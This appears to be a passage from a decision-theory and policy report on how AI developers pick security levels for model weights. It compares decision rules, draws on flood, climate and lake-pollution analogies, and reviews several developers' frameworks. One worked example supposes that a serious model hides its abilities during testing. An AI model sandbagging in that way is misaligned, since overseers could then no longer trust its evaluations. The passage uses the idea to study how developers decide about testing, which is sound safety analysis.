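Berger's timing suits a default level, because a developer pays for much of its security long before any theft. Alary and colleagues' mechanism is also weaker when outsiders suffer most of the harm, because the theft then doesn't empty the budget the company uses to pay for security. Alary and colleagues' result is therefore probably a poor guide to the usual case.

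They also find that ambiguity aversion lowers spending even more if protection makes the possible probabilities more spread out. This finding is more relevant here because an unproven SL5 facility, which might or might not be nearly impenetrable, could plausibly have that effect. Ellsberg similarly noticed that his rule favours current practice over new options with unclear effects, because the risks of current practice seem familiar. He added that confidence in the familiar option may be self-deceptive. A developer that has run SL3 for years without a known theft should take that warning seriously.

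*On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions* draws the same distinction for vaccines, separating uncertainty about the disease from uncertainty about the vaccine's side effects and efficacy. In the laboratory, *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015) found that people without access to insurance spent more on precaution when they knew the probability of a loss than when it was ambiguous. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity* show that people buy less insurance if it might fail to pay, including when the chance of failure is ambiguous. These studies did not examine the security of model weights, but their results do not support the idea that ambiguity automatically makes people buy more protection.

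### Learning from earlier models

A developer who uses a set of forecasts can fail to learn from evidence, because the usual method updates each forecast separately and keeps them all. Halpern and Leung give the example of a robot that drops 1,000 cupcakes down a flight of stairs. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake has broken, and if they are fifteen feet high, ten have. A passer-by reports that the first 100 are fine, which should count in favour of the lower stairs. But the first hypothesis still implies one broken cupcake and the second still implies ten, and both stay in the set with neither favoured over the other.

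The weights they add to minimax regret solve this problem. The report of 100 sound cupcakes lowers the weight of the higher estimate to about 0.39. In their full rule, minimax weighted expected regret, a developer calculates each level's average regret under each forecast, multiplies it by that forecast's weight, and chooses the level whose largest result is smallest.

Under the optimistic forecast, the average regret is 2.65 at SL3 and 5.95 at SL4. Under the pessimistic forecast, it is 13.25 at SL3 and 5.55 at SL4. With equal weights the rule picks SL4, and it switches to SL3 when the pessimistic forecast's weight falls below 0.45. The probability of an ordinary model is 0.90 under the optimistic forecast and 0.70 under the pessimistic one, so each ordinary model multiplies the pessimistic forecast's weight by 0.78. After four ordinary models in a row the weight is 0.37, and the developer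 moves to SL3. These numbers are illustrative. If both forecasts treat training runs as independent, a developer that updates them separately and uses the worst-forecast rule stays at SL4 after any number of ordinary models.

Successive AI models don't meet Halpern and Leung's condition that the process be stable, because each generation is usually more capable than the last. Four harmless models are therefore weaker evidence that the fifth will be harmless than the calculation implies, and a developer would need forecasts that account for the growth in capability.

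### Plans that change and tests nobody wants

Ambiguity-averse rules can also make a developer abandon its own plan or accept a loss to avoid information. Suppose the developer is sure that a model has an 80% chance of being ordinary and a 20% chance of being serious. The average harm is 24, and SL3 has the lowest expected loss, at 10.2. A new test will give a high or a low score, each with 50% probability. Under one theory, only models with high scores can be serious. Under the other, serious models hide their abilities, so only models with low scores can be serious.

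After a high score, the probability of a serious model is 40% on the first theory and zero on the second. After a low score, these figures are reversed. In both cases the worst forecast has an average harm of 43, so the developer moves to SL4. The developer can foresee this before the test, when SL4 has an expected loss of 12.4, so it would accept up to 2.2 of extra loss to avoid running the test (illustrative numbers). A developer that minimised expected loss with a single set of probabilities would never accept extra loss to avoid a test, because it could always ignore the result.

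One reply is that the developer should choose the best plan in advance and keep to it, which here means staying at SL3 whatever the score. But people may find it hard to keep to that plan after seeing an alarming score, and an outsider might reasonably doubt that they would.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed another solution in 2003, which is to enlarge the set of forecasts until the plan and the later choice agree. The developer must include every combination of the beliefs it might hold after each score. One combination gives a 40% chance of a serious model whatever the score, so the developer chooses SL4 from the start. This removes the conflict, but the developer has to give up the one probability it was sure of. The solution also works only for a particular schedule of information, so a developer that added a test halfway through training could face the conflict again.

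Halpern and Leung's weights don't help here, because each score was equally likely under both theories, so the result doesn't favor either one. Evidence on whether serious models hide their abilities would help. The developer would then know what a high score meant, and the test would be worth running.

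## How the rules compare in simulations and other protection decisions

Axioms can show which rules are consistent, but a developer may care more about how well people do when they follow a rule. Researchers have studied this by applying several rules to randomly generated decision problems and to problems in pollution control, climate policy and flood defence. Like a developer securing model weights, governments that price carbon or raise dykes have to pay for protection before they know how much they will need.

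### Random decision problems

Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020), in *The ecological rationality of decision criteria*, simulated a competition among four decision rules. In each round, a computer:

- fills a payoff table with random whole numbers from 0 to 50 (or 0 to 100), for 2 to 15 options;
- draws two, three or seven forecasts at random, which every player shares;
- works out which option each rule selects, and records the payoff.

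Each combination of settings had ten runs of 10,000 rounds. The rule with the highest average payoff should spread through a population where successful players multiply.

The expected-utility players average the forecasts with equal weights. The "maximin" players judge each option by the forecast under which it does worst, as Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed. The other two rules are versions of minimax regret. The first calculates the regret in each outcome, then averages it under each forecast. The second measures regret as the gap between an option's average payoff and the best average payoff available under the same forecast, as in Savage's compromise between forecasters.

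The two versions can lead to different choices. Suppose a bag holds seven red marbles, one blue one and two that could be either colour, and a winning bet pays 3 on blue and 1 on red. Under the first version, the largest average regret is 0.9 for both bets. Under the second, it is 0.2 for red and 0.6 for blue, so the player bets on red.

Expected utility did best overall. In one run of two-player games with three options and seven forecasts, it earned 32.36 against an opponent who used the first version of minimax regret. Both regret rules earned about 32.23 and maximin earned 31.79, so the rules differed by less than 2%. With seven forecasts and at least five options, expected utility's lead was always statistically significant. With two or three options, the first version of minimax regret sometimes did slightly better.

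For decisions without an opponent, the results depended on whether the true probabilities lay within the range of the forecasts. When they did, expected utility had the highest average in almost every setting, followed by the second regret version. Otherwise, the results were similar to those of the games. Maximin was nearly always last.

The test suits expected utility in two ways. Players are scored on their average payoff, which the rule is designed to maximise. The computer also draws the forecasts independently, so their errors tend to cancel when a player averages them. Forecasters of AI progress, however, read the same evidence and may all be wrong in the same direction.

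The simulation also leaves out rare catastrophes. All payoffs are between 0 and 100, and very bad results are as common as very good ones. In the illustrative loss table, by contrast, the loss at SL2 is 4 for an ordinary model and 301 for an extreme one, which has a 1% chance under the optimistic forecast. Even if the simulation included a disaster with a one-in-100,000 chance per round, it would occur in only about one run in ten. Anderson and Zachary's small random test of minimax regret has the same limitation.

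Which forecasts a developer uses may matter more than which of these four rules it applies. In the illustrative example, weighting the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts equally gives an average harm of 46, so the expected-loss rule leads to SL4. The worst-forecast rule and both versions of minimax regret also lead to SL4. A developer that used only the optimistic forecast would choose SL3 under any of the four rules.

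People don't all follow the rule that performs best in the simulation. Giordani, Schlag and Zwart (2007), in *Decision Makers Facing Uncertainty*, matched answers from the European Values Survey to three rules. They found that expected-utility maximisers were more common in northern countries than in southern ones, and the reverse for maximin. Few people fitted minimax regret. These results are weak evidence about which rule works best, but a board that adopted minimax regret might have trouble explaining it.

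### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a problem that includes a possible catastrophe. A town gains from development that pollutes its lake. Above some unknown level of phosphorus, the lake suddenly turns cloudy, perhaps permanently. An AI developer is in a similar position if theft of a model's weights becomes far more harmful once the model passes an unknown level of capability.

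ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, adapts the model. Each year the lake retains 20% of its phosphorus and gains 0.10 from natural sources, plus whatever the town adds. Above the threshold, it also recycles 0.25 a year. If the town adds 0.31 a year, the phosphorus settles at (0.10 + 0.31) / 0.80 = 0.51 without recycling. With a threshold of 0.3, the lake would already be cloudy. Stopping all pollution would lower the phosphorus only to (0.10 + 0.25) / 0.80 = 0.44, so the lake would stay cloudy, but with a threshold of 0.9 it would recover.

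The town thinks the threshold is probably about 0.8 but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Strategy A, which is best if the town fully trusts this estimate, starts with pollution of 0.31. Strategy G starts at 0.01 and keeps a much larger safety margin. A unit of pollution is worth 1 to the town, and a year with a cloudy lake is worth −10. The table gives each strategy's average discounted value over 100 years.

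| True threshold | Strategy A | Strategy G | Regret from choosing the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 |

Lempert and Collins' first robust approach resembles Ellsberg's rule but uses regret. The town gives a weight of z to a strategy's regret under its best guess and 1 − z to its regret under the worst forecast:

V = z × best-guess regret + (1 − z) × worst-case regret

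In the exercise, V is (1 − z) × 293.4 for strategy A and z × 8.0 for strategy G, so the town should choose A only if z is above 0.97. In the illustrative example, a developer that applies the formula to the average regrets needs a weight of only 0.70 on the optimistic forecast to stay at SL3. The town needs much more confidence because its regret from misplaced optimism is 37 times its regret from misplaced caution.

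The figure of 0.97 is rough. ENGS 199.20 could not fully reproduce the original results, estimated strategy G from a graph, and compared only two strategies at two extreme thresholds. A middle strategy could do better than either. Lempert and Collins found that robust strategies can be preferable to maximising expected utility under deep uncertainty about a potential catastrophe. According to *The Lake Problem*, an overview of this research, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock showed in 2003 that maximising expected utility can make such a lake collapse periodically if its threshold is uncertain.

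### Robust satisficing

Lempert and Collins also tried an approach that needs no weights. The town decides how much regret it can accept, then looks for a strategy that stays within that limit over as many thresholds as possible. In their exercise, with a limit of 12, strategy A fails if the threshold is below 0.6, while strategy G stays within the limit at every threshold considered. This is robust satisficing, or seeking acceptable results over many possible futures instead of the best result in the most likely one.

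*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) assesses it as a rule for rational choice, concentrating on Robust Decision Making, a method that researchers at RAND developed around 2000. Analysts simulate each strategy in a large set of futures, identify the conditions in which it fails and use those failures to improve it. One study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies used 1,611 futures. The method's developers often present it as a way to show decision-makers the main trade-offs, and say it does not determine the best strategy.

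In the illustrative regret table, a limit of 12 selects SL4, the only level acceptable for all three models. With a limit of 5, each of the four levels is acceptable for exactly one model, so they tie. The method's developers define a robust strategy as one with small regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad know of no guidance on what counts as small.

Counting the futures in which a security level is acceptable relies on hidden probabilities, because it gives each future equal weight. Suppose the developer keeps the limit of 5 but lists two kinds of ordinary model that would do the same harm. SL2 and SL3 are now acceptable in two of the four futures, and SL4 and SL5 in only one. Listing more kinds of ordinary model therefore favours weaker security, even though the danger hasn't changed.

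Lempert and Collins took inspiration from Martin Starr's 1966 domain criterion, which counts forecasts instead of futures. It gives every possible set of probabilities equal weight and picks the option that is best under the largest share of them. In the illustrative example, SL4 is best under about 90% of these forecasts, SL5 under 8% and SL3 under 2%. This is weaker support for SL4 than it may appear, because the forecasts on average give an extreme model a probability of one in three, which few developers would accept as an estimate.

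Mogensen and Thorstad also question settling for an acceptable result. Starr's criterion is meant to be robust too, yet it is based on which option is best under each forecast. Wanting robustness therefore doesn't explain why a developer should be indifferent between a security level with a regret of 11 in every outcome and another with a regret of 2. The methods are too new to have a track record that could settle the question.

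Info-gap analysis, a related method, starts with a forecast and a minimum acceptable result. It picks the strategy that still achieves this result under the largest forecast error. Suppose the developer starts from the optimistic forecast's average harm of 18.5 and will accept an expected loss of up to 20. The average harm could rise to 32 at SL2, 57 at SL3 or 100 at SL4 before the expected loss exceeded this limit, while SL5 exceeds it even if the forecast is right. Info-gap analysis therefore selects SL4. It selects SL3 if the limit is 12, and SL5 if the limit is 50 (illustrative numbers). A developer that accepts a larger loss chooses a higher security level because it can spend more on guarding against larger forecast errors.

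Zhang and MacKenzie (2016), in *Analyzing Different Decision-Making Methods for Situations with Deep Uncertainty*, applied expected utility, info-gap analysis and Robust Decision Making to allocating limited security resources. When the required minimum utility was between 0.4 and 0.6, the info-gap plan combined features of the expected-utility plans for a strongly risk-averse planner and a risk-neutral one. No plan could achieve a minimum utility of 0.7.

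### Carbon prices

Climate economists disagree about how strongly temperature responds to emissions. In *Climate Policies Under Climate Model Uncertainty*, Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017) took the temperature equations from three prominent models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, and combined each with the same simple model of the world economy. They added a fourth version, contrary to the scientific evidence, in which burning fossil fuels causes no warming. They found the best policy for each version, tested it in the other three and applied several decision rules to the results.

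| Rule | Initial price per tonne of carbon | Model behind the chosen policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | $76 | DICE |
| Minimax regret | $47 | PAGE |
| Minimax regret, without the sceptic model | $51 | FUND |
| Equal weight on the best and worst cases | $47 | PAGE |
| Best case only | $0 | Sceptic |

Maximin selects the DICE policy because emissions cause the most warming in that version. Minimax regret gives a lower carbon price because it also counts the loss from setting the price too high if warming is milder. Adding the sceptic model lowers the minimax-regret price from $51 to $47, although Rezai and van der Ploeg give no scientific reason to believe that model. As in the British capacity auctions, an extreme scenario can affect the result no matter how unlikely it is.

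Averaging Rezai and van der Ploeg's welfare figures across the models, with each model equally likely, gives the expected-utility choice. It matches the minimax-regret choice of $47 with the sceptic model and $51 without it, though the margins are tiny. The prices are only illustrative. Rezai and van der Ploeg considered four candidate policies, and their simplified models leave out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

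A second paper, *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers* (van der Ploeg and Rezai, 2017), allowed the carbon price to take any value. Someone who fully accepts the science should charge $21.1 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020, while someone who gives the deniers a 10% chance of being right should charge $19.1. Maximin, minimax regret and ambiguity aversion also support a carbon price. The two papers share authors and much of their modelling, so they are not independent evidence.

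The rules agree on pricing carbon because an unnecessary price does less damage than unchecked warming. In the first paper, the policy without a carbon price has a regret of 0.616 if DICE is right, while the DICE policy has a regret of 0.273 if the sceptics are right. The step from SL3 to SL4 in the illustrative example is similar, because it saves far more on an extreme model than it wastes on an ordinary one. The step from SL4 to SL5 wastes more on an ordinary model than it saves on an extreme one, so there is much less reason to expect the rules to agree on it.

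### Dyke heights

The Netherlands based its flood standards on a cost-benefit method that Van Dantzig published in 1956. In this method, the chance of a flood falls exponentially as a dyke gets higher relative to the sea. In *Sea Level Rise and Optimal Flood Protection under Uncertainty*, Prins, van der Ploeg and van den Bremer (2025) extend the method to an uncertain future and find that uncertainty about sea level always justifies more protection, while uncertainty about the economy can justify more or less.

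A small example shows why, and how the rules differ. Suppose each metre added to a dyke costs 1 and cuts the chance of a flood to a tenth. If the sea rises by h metres, the loss from adding x metres is

x + 4.34 × 10^(h − x)

Here 4.34 is the expected flood damage if the dyke and the sea both stay as they are. The best addition is 1 metre if the sea does not rise and 2 metres if it rises by 1 metre. If the government considers only those two outcomes, the rules give these heights:

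| Rule | Metres added (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, both outcomes equally likely | 1.74 |
| Maximin | 2.00 |
| Minimax regret | 1.59 |

If the sea were certain to rise by half a metre, the best addition would be 1.5 metres. Uncertainty adds 0.24 metres under the expected-loss rule because the higher sea level increases the risk more than the lower one reduces it. The same is true of harm from theft if it grows exponentially with capability. Minimax regret gives the lowest dyke of the three rules, as if the chance of the higher sea level were 32%, so a rule that ignores probabilities does not always lead to more caution.

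Planners can also combine the methods. *Regional economic analysis of flood defence heights at the German Baltic Sea* (van der Pol, Hinkel and colleagues, 2021) applies cost-benefit analysis, robust optimisation and info-gap analysis in turn to look for flood protection that is efficient and robust. It uses all three because uncertainty about sea levels and future exposure to floods makes it hard to optimise protection from risk estimates alone.

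The best height for a flood defence today also depends on whether the government can change it later. *A Minimax Regret Analysis of Flood Risk Management Strategies Under Climate Change* (van der Pol, Gabbert and colleagues, 2017) used a conceptual model to compare a fixed minimax-regret plan with one that allows for new information about sea levels and river flows. Allowing for new information changed the best initial investment, and the adaptive plans were more robust than the fixed ones.

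### Applying the results to model weights

A government can choose almost any carbon price or dyke height, but a developer has only a few security levels. Rules that favour slightly different amounts of protection would therefore often select the same level, except near the cut-off between two levels. The number of options also affects how Galeazzi and Galeazzi's results apply. Their first regret rule was competitive with expected utility when there were two or three options, but expected utility did better with five or more. A developer choosing among SL2 to SL5 has four options, which falls between those ranges.

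Thieves also react to defences, unlike the sea. A calculation designed for floods therefore undervalues a security level that deters thieves, and overvalues one that a determined state can overcome by using more resources. Galeazzi and Galeazzi's games do have opponents, but the payoffs are random, and the opponents don't study a player's defences before choosing their moves.

A simulation's average can include losses that a developer will probably never experience. Suppose the optimistic forecast is right and the developer stays at SL3. With illustrative numbers, the chance that someone steals an extreme model is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3% per training run. An average over 10,000 simulated runs would include about 30 such thefts, but a developer that does ten runs has a 97% chance of experiencing none. A developer could therefore use a poor rule for years and see nothing wrong with the results.

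Developers get little feedback about theft, whereas the town can measure its lake every year. They do learn about capability after each training run, so the finding that future learning changes today's best investment should apply to that part of the problem. A developer that could activate SL5 within six months has a better case for a lower default than one that would need several years.

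## Which rules current security policies resemble

Developers publish policies that set capability thresholds, security standards and procedures for moving between them. None of the policies discussed here names a decision rule, so matching one to Wald's or Savage's rule requires interpretation, and a single decision often fits several rules.

### A need that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The security part of the standard aims to prevent non-state attackers from stealing model weights. Earlier models had run under ASL-2, which protects against opportunistic theft.

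Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the stronger standard, ASL-3. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the need for ASL-4 but not for ASL-3.

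Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to keep the lower standard. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It then had to check that the model did not also need the next standard up.

In terms of the loss table, Anthropic crossed out the capability outcomes it could exclude and prepared for the worst one left. Maximin does the same when applied to a shortened list of outcomes. In the illustrative example, it picks SL3 if the largest remaining harm is between 6.7 and 35, and a higher level if it is above 35. Anthropic's choice therefore depended as much on excluding the need for ASL-4 as on failing to exclude the need for ASL-3.

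The resemblance is limited because no test can rule out a dangerous capability completely, and the question under version 2.2 was only whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold. Someone still had to judge how low the probability needed to be.

The decision also fits the expected-loss rule. In the illustrative example, if a developer is sure that its model is either ordinary or serious, SL3 has a lower expected loss than SL2 once the chance of a serious model exceeds about 1.8%. A developer that could not rule out a serious model would probably put the chance higher than that, so it would make the same choice under either rule.

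Some of Anthropic's reasons sound more like weighing costs and benefits. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to use the stronger protections for its next top model whether or not the model needed them. It wanted them in place before they became necessary and expected to find and fix flaws along the way. In its announcement, Anthropic described this as erring on the side of caution, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests put the model below the threshold.

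The company was less cautious about who might steal the weights. In the same month, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the standard addresses a weapons threat in which many people use an unguarded model, and this is more likely to result from a widely shared trick for bypassing safeguards than from theft. The company thought insiders added little to the risk because few employees could steal the weights. A maximin developer would have had to plan for any insider it could not rule out.

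### From commitment to recommendation

A rule that depends on ruling out capabilities gets harder to follow as models approach the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The assessment also relied on subjective judgement more than the company liked. Anthropic still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold.

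The security required at the thresholds beyond it would have cost much more. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect weights against states, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic expected to require the same for a model that substantially helped a state's weapons programme. If it had failed to rule out either capability, it would have needed security that no leading developer has reached.

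On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Williams and Freund report two justifications in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. One is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. The other is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

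The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows the parts of version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, that matter most for weights.

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
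| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Ambitious security research, and logging and analysis of all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

Security near SL4 thus went from a commitment to a recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing protections but, according to Williams and Freund, changed its starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, it started from strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

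Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also gave the company more room to loosen its restrictions than many readers realised. Williams and Freund report that the first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", while the second allowed it if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, a member of Anthropic's staff concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise.

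Developers across the industry still bear the burden of proving safety. A developer should make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by stealing weights. It should calibrate its security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. This applies worst-case reasoning to the thief, which is easier to defend than applying it to the model.

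However, the recommended level, SL4, may not achieve the stated aim. For automated research, the argument should cover even teams backed by top-tier states. SL4 does not protect against those states' top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation.

Anthropic's own decisions now look more like cost-benefit analysis. In its regular risk reports, the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. If it relies partly on the argument that rivals would impose similar risks anyway, it must also describe how its models and protections compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, must approve the report. Like the expected-loss rule, the policy allows benefits to offset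 risks, but it does not require probabilities or a calculation.

The policy still includes promises to delay under certain conditions. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make the strong argument. It makes a similar promise if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. If a rival has such a model and protects it badly, which is the case that worries the company, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

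### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic can meet the automated-research threshold on a forecast, which is unusual for a default level. The policy gives two ways to cross it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company can "observe or expect", if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

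Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, a normal year multiplies effective scale by 9 and a year at double pace by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had determined that it met this threshold. As Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on its expectations for future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on anything its current models had shown. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible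 because the later one concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

Zinner also compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. The determination followed on 10 November.

That sequence is the best argument for letting forecasts count. Benchmarks measure models that already exist, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is over and the weights have been on servers for months. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. A policy that took effect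 only once researchers agreed on the measurement would not have applied during the period it was meant to cover.

But outsiders cannot check a forecast the way they can check a test result. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts about future models, and according to Zinner, the filing does not specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

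The determination also does not oblige Anthropic to adopt SL4. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out the security research and monitoring in the table, test its models' alignment and its safeguards, and report on all of these. A forecast can now trigger action before the evidence arrives, as a default level requires, but the action is mostly preparation. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has not said that any existing model does, so it is unclear how far this requirement now applies.

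### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

In early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. The following comparison uses texts from 2025, and later versions may differ, since Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with a Critical capability needs them during development too. Staff must show that the safeguards are sufficient, and an internal advisory group reviews their case. The framework has its own security standard and does not name a RAND level. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. OpenAI's reasoning was much like Anthropic's in May and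 fits maximin and expected loss equally well.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends roughly SL2 on RAND's scale for its thresholds on weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for AI that could automate that research. Staff test for early warning signs and set the alert below the threshold to leave a margin for progress before the next tests. The margin is therefore a modest forecast of that progress. A developer that chose it by weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a late one would be using something close to the newspaper seller's formula.

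The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must define a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. The developer must also justify its assessment to the EU's AI Office and estimate when its models will reach higher tiers of risk. The Code lets the developer choose the security level and does not require SL3 or SL4 by name.

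The Code also contains an exemption relevant to the dispute over competitors. A developer need not meet the security commitment for a model less capable than another whose weights anyone can download. Stealing such a model would presumably add little harm, because the thief could already download a better one.

### If the thief could go elsewhere

The same argument applies in weaker form when an equivalent model is only probably available. Suppose a thief has a 0.8 probability of getting an equivalent model from someone else, whatever the developer does. Theft then adds harm only in the remaining fifth of cases, so the expected harm it adds falls from 5, 100 and 500 to 1, 20 and 100. The table shows the new losses, using illustrative numbers, with the smallest figure for each rule in bold.

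| Level | Loss: ordinary | Loss: serious | Loss: extreme (largest loss) | Expected loss, optimistic forecast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 1.6 | 13 | 61 | **3.2** | 41 |
| SL3 | 3.3 | 9 | 33 | 4.1 | 13 |
| SL4 | 10.1 | 12 | **20** | 10.4 | **8.5** |
| SL5 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 42 | 40.1 | 38.4 |

Under the optimistic forecast, the expected-loss rule now picks SL2 instead of SL3. Maximin drops from SL5 to SL4, and minimax regret stays at SL4. Under the pessimistic forecast, the expected-loss rule moves from SL4 to SL3. How much competition matters thus depends on the rule, as the probabilities at which each one changes its choice show:

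| Rule (illustrative numbers) | SL5 | SL4 | SL3 | SL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, optimistic forecast | Never | Never | Below 0.64 | Above 0.64 |
| Expected loss, pessimistic forecast | Never | Below 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.91 | Above 0.91 |
| Minimax regret | Never | Below 0.84 | 0.84 to 0.97 | Above 0.97 |
| Maximin | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

The case for counting only added harm is that a decision should depend on what it can change. If a thief will have an equivalent model anyway, the damage occurs at every security level and cancels out when the developer compares them. Spending 7 more on SL4 to prevent that damage would waste money the developer could spend on something that helps.

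The total loss can still be large. With an extreme model, the unavoidable harm is 0.8 × 500 = 400, so the full loss at SL4 is 420, not 20. A developer that reported only the 20 would badly mislead the public. In its policy, Anthropic guards against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small.

One objection is that 0.8 cannot be right for every outcome. Rivals are likely to have an equivalent of an ordinary model, but an extreme model from a leading developer may have no equivalent anywhere. If the figure is 0.8 for ordinary and serious models and zero for an extreme one, the added harms are 1, 20 and 500. The choices are then the same as before accounting for competitors: SL3 for expected loss under the optimistic forecast, SL5 for maximin and SL4 for minimax regret.

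Timing also weakens the discount. A thief who could get an equivalent model in six months still gains six months from a theft today, and during a period of fast progress that lead may be most of the model's value to a state.

Anyone who uses a worst-case rule because they distrust probabilities is also being inconsistent if they rely on the 0.8, because it is itself a probability and is no better grounded than a capability forecast. A maximin developer should use the worst plausible value instead, which might well be zero.

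The most serious objection is that weak security at some developers can justify weak security at the others. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers have equivalent serious models, and that the first theft from any of them does 100 units of harm while further thefts add none. Thefts are independent, and each developer has a 30% chance of losing its weights at SL3 and a 10% chance at SL4. Each developer counts all the harm its own security could prevent. If the other four are at SL3, the chance that none of them loses its weights is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The fifth developer's security matters only in those cases, so a theft from it would add 24 units of expected harm, and SL3 is its best choice. If the other four are at SL4, that chance is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and SL4 is its best choice.

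| All five developers at | Added harm from one developer's theft | That developer's best level | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 2.6 | SL2 | 104 |
| SL3 | 24 | SL3 | 98 |
| SL4 | 66 | SL4 | 91 |

Each row is stable because no developer gains by changing its security level alone. All five would do better at SL4, yet each could defend its place in a worse row with a correct calculation of added harm. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong protections would help keep the group at SL4, but it would not move the group there from SL3. Regulation could, and Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own account of the problem.

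The developer is also the one that estimates the discount. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept its old commitments and relied on the exit clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal contribution to risk was small even when it was not. The approval rules in version 3 reduce that incentive but don't remove it, because the company still writes the analysis.

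Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is mainly about the cost of delay. It raises C in the loss formula but does not change H, so someone could accept it and still think that a theft of Anthropic's weights would do nearly its full harm.

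### Choosing from the levels that exist

Every calculation so far has included security levels that the developer may not be able to use. The leading developers are at or just below SL3, and higher levels take years to build. The next table compares only the existing levels, then adds SL4. It uses the original illustrative harms and the optimistic forecast.

| Rule | SL2 and SL3 available | SL4 also available |
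|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | SL3 (8.55 against 12.10) | SL3 (8.55 against 11.85 for SL4) |
| Maximin | SL3 (153 against 301) | SL4 (60) |
| Minimax regret | SL3 (0.5 against 148) | SL4 (6.5) |

With two levels available, the rules all select SL3, and the expected-loss rule does so under the pessimistic forecast too. A board's choice between maximin and expected loss therefore wouldn't change how it protects this month's training run. The rules give different results only once SL4 is an option, so the choice between them matters mainly for deciding what security to build.

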